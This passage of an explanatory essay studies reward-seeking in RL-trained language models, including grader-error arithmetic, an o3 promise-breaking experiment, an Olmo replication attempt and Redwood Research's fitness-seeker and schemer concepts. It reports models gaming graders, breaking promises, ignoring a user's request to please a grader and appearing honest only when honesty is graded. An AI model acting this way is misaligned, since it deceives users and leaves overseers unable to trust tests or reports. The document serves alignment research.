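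Still, a model that pursues what its designer intends earns as much reward as one that pursues reward, as long as the grader never disagrees with the designer. Suppose the grader favours the intended action on 95% of tasks. A disposition to follow the designer then earns 0.95 per task, and a disposition to follow the grader earns 1. If the two started out equally common and each round of training multiplied the odds of each by its average reward, the second would be 169 times as common as the first after 100 rounds. With 99.9% agreement, it would be only 1.1 times as common. Real training is much more complicated, but the calculation shows why rare grading errors could matter.

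Variety in training may have a similar effect. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training lets reward-seeking outcompete such tricks even if it starts out rarer.

#### Evidence from o3

Højmark and colleagues tested whether models follow their graders by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, without safety training. The table shows how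 often each copy broke the promise.

| | Believed that the grader rewards finishing | Believed that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% figure matters as much as the 87% because it shows that the later version was very honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. It would therefore have looked trustworthy on an ordinary honesty test whose grader rewards honesty. The result also shows that explaining an objective has limits, since both copies had information about what the leadership wanted.

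Later versions also sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described conflicts between users and developers, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

The test measures whether beliefs about the grader change a model's choices. As with representational utility in an organism, such a change doesn't establish that the model wants reward for its own sake, because it might seek a high score to protect some other goal.

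The finding may not hold for all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ. Reward-seeking therefore seems to be a possible but not inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

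### Why pursuing the reward is no safer

Designers can control a reward-seeking model by setting its reward, but only for behavior that the grader evaluates, and only to the extent that it grades correctly. In one case that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but attached data showed that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

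Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says the main near-term danger is that such systems try to do well only in ways that people can check. That would be especially harmful in AI safety research, where a convincing but wrong result may be hard to spot. The systems' motives may also change during use, for example as copies of a model share information and begin to coordinate.

Correcting a reward-seeker is difficult. Training against one bad behaviour may teach it only that this behaviour loses reward in this setting. If it correctly predicts what the grader will reward throughout training, it gets full reward, so training does not push it towards a different goal.

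Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses "fitness" to mean whatever lets a way of thinking survive training and influence the finished model. Some systems might pursue reward, and others might pursue that influence directly, even if that reduced their reward. Others might be "schemers", which seek influence to achieve a further goal. A mixture of narrower motives could also produce the behaviour that training favours, and human tastes most resemble such a mixture.

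Reward-seekers have some advantages for the designer. They should be fairly easy to notice at first. Developers could give a model real control of its own training in an isolated setting. If the model believed the offer and cared only about its current reward, it would in theory set that reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that monitors a copy of itself would also probably report misbehaviour, because reporting earns reward and covering up does not. But if developers train against these warning signs, they may produce a harder-to-detect model that avoids the test or seeks influence instead.

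The economic models suggest that a designer with an imperfect grader might instead want an AI system to have the kind of attachment people have to intermediate goods such as food. In people, this attachment became a fault in terms of reproductive fitness once those goods stopped leading to descendants. An AI system that valued honesty as people value food would keep its promise whatever it believed about the grader. But it would lose a little reward each time the grader favoured a lie, so continued training would tend to wear the value away unless the designer corrected the grader first.
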